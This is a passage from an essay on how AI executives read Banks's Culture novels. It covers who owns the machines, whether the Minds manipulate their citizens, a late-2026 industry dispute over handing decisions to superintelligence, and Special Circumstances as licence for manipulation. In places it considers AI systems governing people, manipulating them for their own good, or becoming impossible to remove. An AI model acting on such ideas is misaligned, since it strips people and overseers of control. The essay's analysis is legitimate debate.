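### A target instead of a forecast

The best defence of using the Culture this way is that a goal can be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely. Few people in 1900 would have predicted the end of smallpox, but it was still worth wanting. If the Culture is a goal, Ferguson's unlikely assumptions become work to do. Researchers would have to solve alignment, and voters and governments would have to agree on how to share the proceeds.

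Some people promote fiction for roughly this purpose. Beatrice Erkers, for example, runs a programme at the Foresight Institute that circulates constructive visions of the future. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), she asked two science fiction novelists why our imaginations keep sliding towards empire and catastrophe. One of them, the historian Ada Palmer, said that people in a crisis look to other periods, real and imagined, for alternatives. During and after the French Revolution, people dressed in what they thought the ancient Romans had worn.

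Readers who treat the Culture as one alternative among many can take the parts they like, or decide they don't want such a society before anyone builds it. Amodei kept its moral intuitions and left out the rule of the Minds. Beddoes read *Excession* on Musk's recommendation and decided that she didn't want to live like that.

Treating the Culture as a picture of the future also has dangers. Elbein (2025), introducing a guest essay by Nathan Goldwag in *The Fatal Allure of Yesterday's Tomorrows*, observed that science fiction's technologies can feel consistent and real even when they are invented and perhaps impossible. He worried that powerful men were chasing mirages. After several novels full of kind superintelligences, it is easy to believe in one, and a reader could forget that Banks never explained how to make one.

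The consequences of falling short also matter. A country that achieved a tenth of the Culture's abundance would still be very rich, but a company that built something as powerful as a Mind and only partly succeeded in making it kind might kill everyone. The Culture is therefore a reasonable target if people are prepared to slow down when alignment is going badly, but otherwise a reckless one.

Musk can't easily use this defence. He presents the books as a guide to what the future will be like, gives a date for the end of money, and says he couldn't stop AI if he tried. Ferguson is right to judge that as a forecast. His objection is weaker against Hassabis, who called the Culture the best picture of a future after AGI but, at least in the quotation, gave no date or probability for it.

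## Do the leaders misread Banks, and do they want machines to govern?

Ferguson doubts that anyone could build the Culture. Critics more often complain that the businessmen who praise the Culture have missed its politics, since they own the sort of companies it did away with.

### Who would own the machines?

Carroll says he too enjoys authors he disagrees with and doesn't mind Musk doing so, but he is puzzled that Musk seems to love the idea of a spacefaring utopia without having looked at how it works. The Culture has a saying, "Money is a sign of poverty", and according to *Excession* practically the only private property it recognises is thought and memory. Its citizens routinely change sex, whereas Musk has become what Carroll calls reactionary about gender. Musk has also recommended *Surface Detail*, whose villain, Joiler Veppers, is an absurdly rich man who rapes, tortures and enslaves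 people. Carroll sees Veppers as an illustration of what money and power do to a person.

Constance Grady made the same charge against Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg in the Vox article *The tech billionaires are missing the point of their favorite sci-fi series* (2025). She called Banks "an odd choice for a bunch of tech billionaires" because he was a socialist who hated the super-rich. Bezos had said he found the books' "utopian element" very attractive, and Grady reported that he made a second attempt to adapt them for Amazon in February 2025.

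In *The Culture War*, an essay for the magazine Blood Knife, Schiller suggests that the books appeal to men like Musk and Bezos because such men already live much like citizens of the Culture, except that workers rather than machines meet their every whim. They may therefore see the Culture as a society of people like themselves. Schiller also thinks the novels make this easy because they rarely argue for their politics and never show the Culture being founded, so a socialist can imagine reaching it through Marxism and a libertarian through free markets. Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, attributes Musk's failure to understand Banks to his class as well as his money.

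In his 1994 essay, Banks wrote that he was convinced a planned economy can be more productive than a market, and morally preferable. He called the market "a crude and essentially blind system" that does not distinguish between unused material and the suffering of conscious beings. He described the people of the Culture as "hippie commies with hyper-weapons". When Roberts asked about American libertarians who admired the Culture, Banks said he pretty much despised their philosophy, and wondered which part of "not having private property" they had missed. According to Schiller, he belonged to the Scottish Socialist Party.

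None of this obliges his readers to agree with him. *Apes do Read Banks, Elon, they Just Don't Understand Him* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2025), written by someone who has taught *The Player of Games* at least ten times, is scathing about Musk but admits that missing a book's politics "happens". Plenty of people love Orson Scott Card's *Speaker for the Dead* despite Card's views. In *POP culture*, a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed selfishness and free markets, claimed that the Culture seems to embody the essential virtues of Rand's social theory. Banks would have been appalled, but the essay shows that a reader can want abundance and personal freedom without wanting a planned economy.

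The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks it is the critics who are confused. Marx expected communism to arrive only after capitalism had become productive enough, so the Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* describes Musk, Bezos and their class as "the very handmaids of that world to come". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a socialist future can't have capitalist origins. But Marx also expected the workers to take over the factories, and the Institute leaves out that step. Without it, companies could become efficient enough to supply everyone and still charge for everything.

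Readers who keep Banks's hope for abundance but drop his economics therefore need some other answer to the question of who will own the machines. The leaders have said little about it:

- **Musk** wants the Treasury to send people cheques, which would give them an income from machines that somebody else owned. In 2018 he wrote "I am actually a socialist", but not the kind who moves resources from the most productive to the least productive. If robots did nearly all the work, his cheques would do exactly that.
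- **Amodei**, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined one possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. That covers who would distribute the wealth, but not who would own the machines. His own company sold shares to the public in November 2026.
- **Hassabis** runs a lab that belongs to Google, and his known remarks about Banks don't mention ownership.

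The charge of misreading fits Musk best. Hassabis, Bezos and Zuckerberg said they liked the books, and Amodei borrowed an argument about values. Musk claimed to share Banks's politics when he called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, but he has shown no sign of wanting to abolish private property.

### Are the people of the Culture free?

Nobody owns the Minds either, and they hold nearly all the power. Jacobs pointed out in *The New Atlantis* that their power extends to how people think. The Minds designed the Culture's language, Marain, to shape its speakers in suitable ways. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh's personality changes when he stops using it. The Minds also oversee entertainment and the drug glands, and Jacobs noted that resentment rarely lasts under such conditions.

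Some readers go much further and argue that the Minds have manipulated the whole population. Their main evidence is that the Culture's trillions of people, drawn from several species, are strangely alike. Anyone could presumably use the Culture's technology to raise an army of clones, but nobody does. Special Circumstances has to hire an outsider, Zakalwe, when it needs a ruthless soldier. Gurgeh counts as a misfit because he is competitive and easily bored, though he would hardly stand out on Earth. These readers conclude that the Minds must have removed any serious dissent, through propaganda or genetic engineering, and that they keep humans as pampered pets.

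The novels contain a milder version of this complaint. In a passage that Boucher and McAvan quote from *Look to Windward*, Ziller, a composer from outside the Culture, mocks its citizens for building a paradise without danger and then finding their lives so hollow that they have to invent false dangers.

There is a good case on the other side. People in the Culture can vote, refuse to be monitored and leave. A large part of the population split off over the war with the Idirans, and Schiller lists other disputes that divided the society, including how far to interfere with its neighbours. Rulers who wanted obedience would be unlikely to allow this. A language designed to make people kinder also may not harm them. Every language and upbringing shapes people, and speaking the language of Azad made Gurgeh more callous. Banks told the Scottish Socialist Voice in 2002 that he thought of the Culture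 as "a society that anybody could be happy in".

The happiness of the Culture's citizens doesn't show that they are free from manipulation, because people engineered to be content would also be happy. Their right to leave is better evidence, although those who left had also grown up with Marain and altered genes. But the theory of mass manipulation relies on the assumption that the Minds prevented everything missing from the novels. Banks may have left out clone armies simply because he didn't want to write about them.

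A simpler objection doesn't depend on a conspiracy. The humans of the Culture can do almost anything they like, but they couldn't remove the Minds if the Minds turned against them. Political philosophers who define freedom as not living at someone else's mercy would say that these humans aren't free, however well the Minds behave. Banks could reply that people this happy have no reason to care, but that reply works only for fictional Minds, whose kindness he can guarantee as the author.

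### The handover dispute of November 2026

A similar question divided the AI industry in late 2026. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Unnamed sources told her that some employees had reached a consensus that this would happen, and in many cases should, provided it was safe. The reasoning resembles the familiar argument that people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Likewise, once AI is clearly better at preventing disasters, it may be unethical to refuse its decisions.

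Leaders at other companies had been publicly attacking this view, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had lectured at Harvard in October on what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quoted him as saying that people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He told Axios that some people do think it is good.

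Mills also collected remarks by Amodei. In February 2026 he said that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans. He also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. The collection includes an old slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". This sounds somewhat like the Culture, although Banks's Minds are not confined.

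Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. In his view, Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

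He also complained that his rivals repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products, as Mills reported in a second Axios article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). According to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that Axios stood by its reporting and that the article "speaks for itself".

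The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks. Castro wrote that Amodei had pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he defended democratic oversight. Both accounts can be right if he cited the remarks that helped him but did not address the ones Axios had quoted.

Most of those remarks concern tasks, so they don't show that he wants AI to govern. The exception is his idea about AI systems distributing resources, which is a large part of what governments do. But he offered it as one possibility, in an essay where he also doubted whether governments should hand their economic policy to an AI, so "surrendering free will" was an unfair summary of his views.

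His distinction is harder to maintain when machines take over thousands of tasks at once. Castro quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Even if each handover were sensible and reversible when it happened, together they could leave nobody able to take the decisions back.

The Culture shows how this could happen in a democracy. It would arguably pass Amodei's test on paper, since its citizens hold referendums. Yet the Minds carry out the decisions and understand the consequences far better than the voters do. To rule out that kind of future, humans would need to keep the ability to overrule the machines and to manage without them, as well as the vote. Amodei's call for meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build its successors is a step in that direction.

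Amodei praised the Culture's values, not its government, so his praise of Banks isn't evidence that he secretly wants Minds to rule. People admire ancient Athens for its philosophy without wanting to bring back slavery. We can't tell from Hassabis's phrase about the best picture of a post-AGI future which parts of the picture he likes.

Musk is closer to accepting machine government. He expects humans to lose control and doubts that anyone should prevent it, though he mostly presents this as something that will happen whether or not he wants it.

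### Does Special Circumstances excuse present harm?

Boucher and McAvan focus less on what the leaders want than on what the novels help them excuse. They start with a problem in the industry's own story, which is that AI may put many people out of work before it brings abundance. They cite projections of 30 to 40 percent unemployment among white-collar workers in the decade after companies adopt AI. They doubt that AI will permanently replace mental labour, but expect it to make such labour much cheaper. Either way, they argue, faith in a coming superintelligence makes the damage seem acceptable.

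Boucher and McAvan trace part of this attitude to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of 10^58 possible digital lives. The roughly ten billion (10^10) people likely to be alive in the middle of this century are one part in 10^48 of that total, so someone who simply added up lives would give them almost no weight. The arithmetic is right, but Boucher and McAvan don't show that Musk, Hassabis or Amodei reasons this way.

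Banks is relevant because his novels make this future look friendly. They also contain Special Circumstances, a service that breaks the Culture's rules for the sake of its values. Boucher and McAvan compare it to the "state of exception" described by the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought real power belongs to whoever can suspend the normal rules in an emergency. They quote a passage from *Consider Phlebas* in which the service, more than any other branch, embodies "what the society as a whole really stood for". They think Banks meant this ironically. A reader who misses the irony could conclude that manipulating people is fine if the goal is good enough, and that an AI company may do the same.

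Their evidence is close reading and public quotations. The close reading shows that the novels could serve this purpose, but it isn't always reliable. They write that a marshal kills the emperor in *The Player of Games*, but the emperor dies from a deflected shot from his own weapon. The quotations show that several executives like Banks, but none of those executives mentions Special Circumstances. They also put a lot of weight on the name of Musk's family office, Excession, as a sign that he sees himself as a superior intellect, beyond ordinary morality, manipulating both the AIs and the White House, though he may simply have liked the book.

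Five months after their article, Musk recommended Banks when The Economist's editor pressed him on how people would live after losing their jobs. This is a better example of the use they describe, because he answered a question about harm in the near future with a pleasant distant one. But he proposed the cheques in the same interview, so he wasn't relying on the novels alone. Their account fits Amodei less well. According to Mills, Amodei said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit the disruption to jobs.

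Boucher and McAvan argue that fiction has influenced the tech industry's ideology without strictly determining it. They reject the view, which the novelist Charles Stross argued for in Scientific American in 2023, that Silicon Valley's billionaires are trying to make the science fiction of their youth come true. They call Banks's novels "ideological readymades", meaning stories that people can pick up to justify what they already want to do, and they expect the industry's interest in Banks to be temporary. They also say that their reading of Banks is neither the only one nor the most common.

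This modest claim is plausible, but it doesn't show that the books changed any company's decisions. If executives use the novels only to justify plans they already had, they would have carried out those plans anyway. OpenAI is a rough comparison, because there is no good evidence that Altman has read Banks, yet his company has pursued the same kind of AI as its rivals. Competition, investors' money and the hope of curing diseases seem enough to explain that choice.

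Private documents would be much better evidence than interviews. An email or board minutes written before a decision and citing the novels as a reason for it would be strong evidence, as would testimony from someone who was present when the decision was made. Such documents do come out in court, as the "god in a box" slide did. A choice that cost a company money and made sense only because of the books would also be good evidence.

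The claim about excuses is easier to test, because it concerns audiences as well as executives. Boucher and McAvan did not run such a test, but researchers could show participants a plan that would eliminate many jobs, add a description of the Culture for half of them, and see whether that half objected less.

The novels might also influence AI without persuading any executive. Finn (2026) points out in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* that AI models train on stories about AI, and argues that these stories shape how the models behave. Anthropic has trained some models on invented stories in which AI assistants give good advice in ethically difficult situations. A lab could test whether Banks's novels affect behavior by training two copies of a small model, only one of them on the Culture novels, and comparing how they behave when they could manipulate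 someone for that person's own good.
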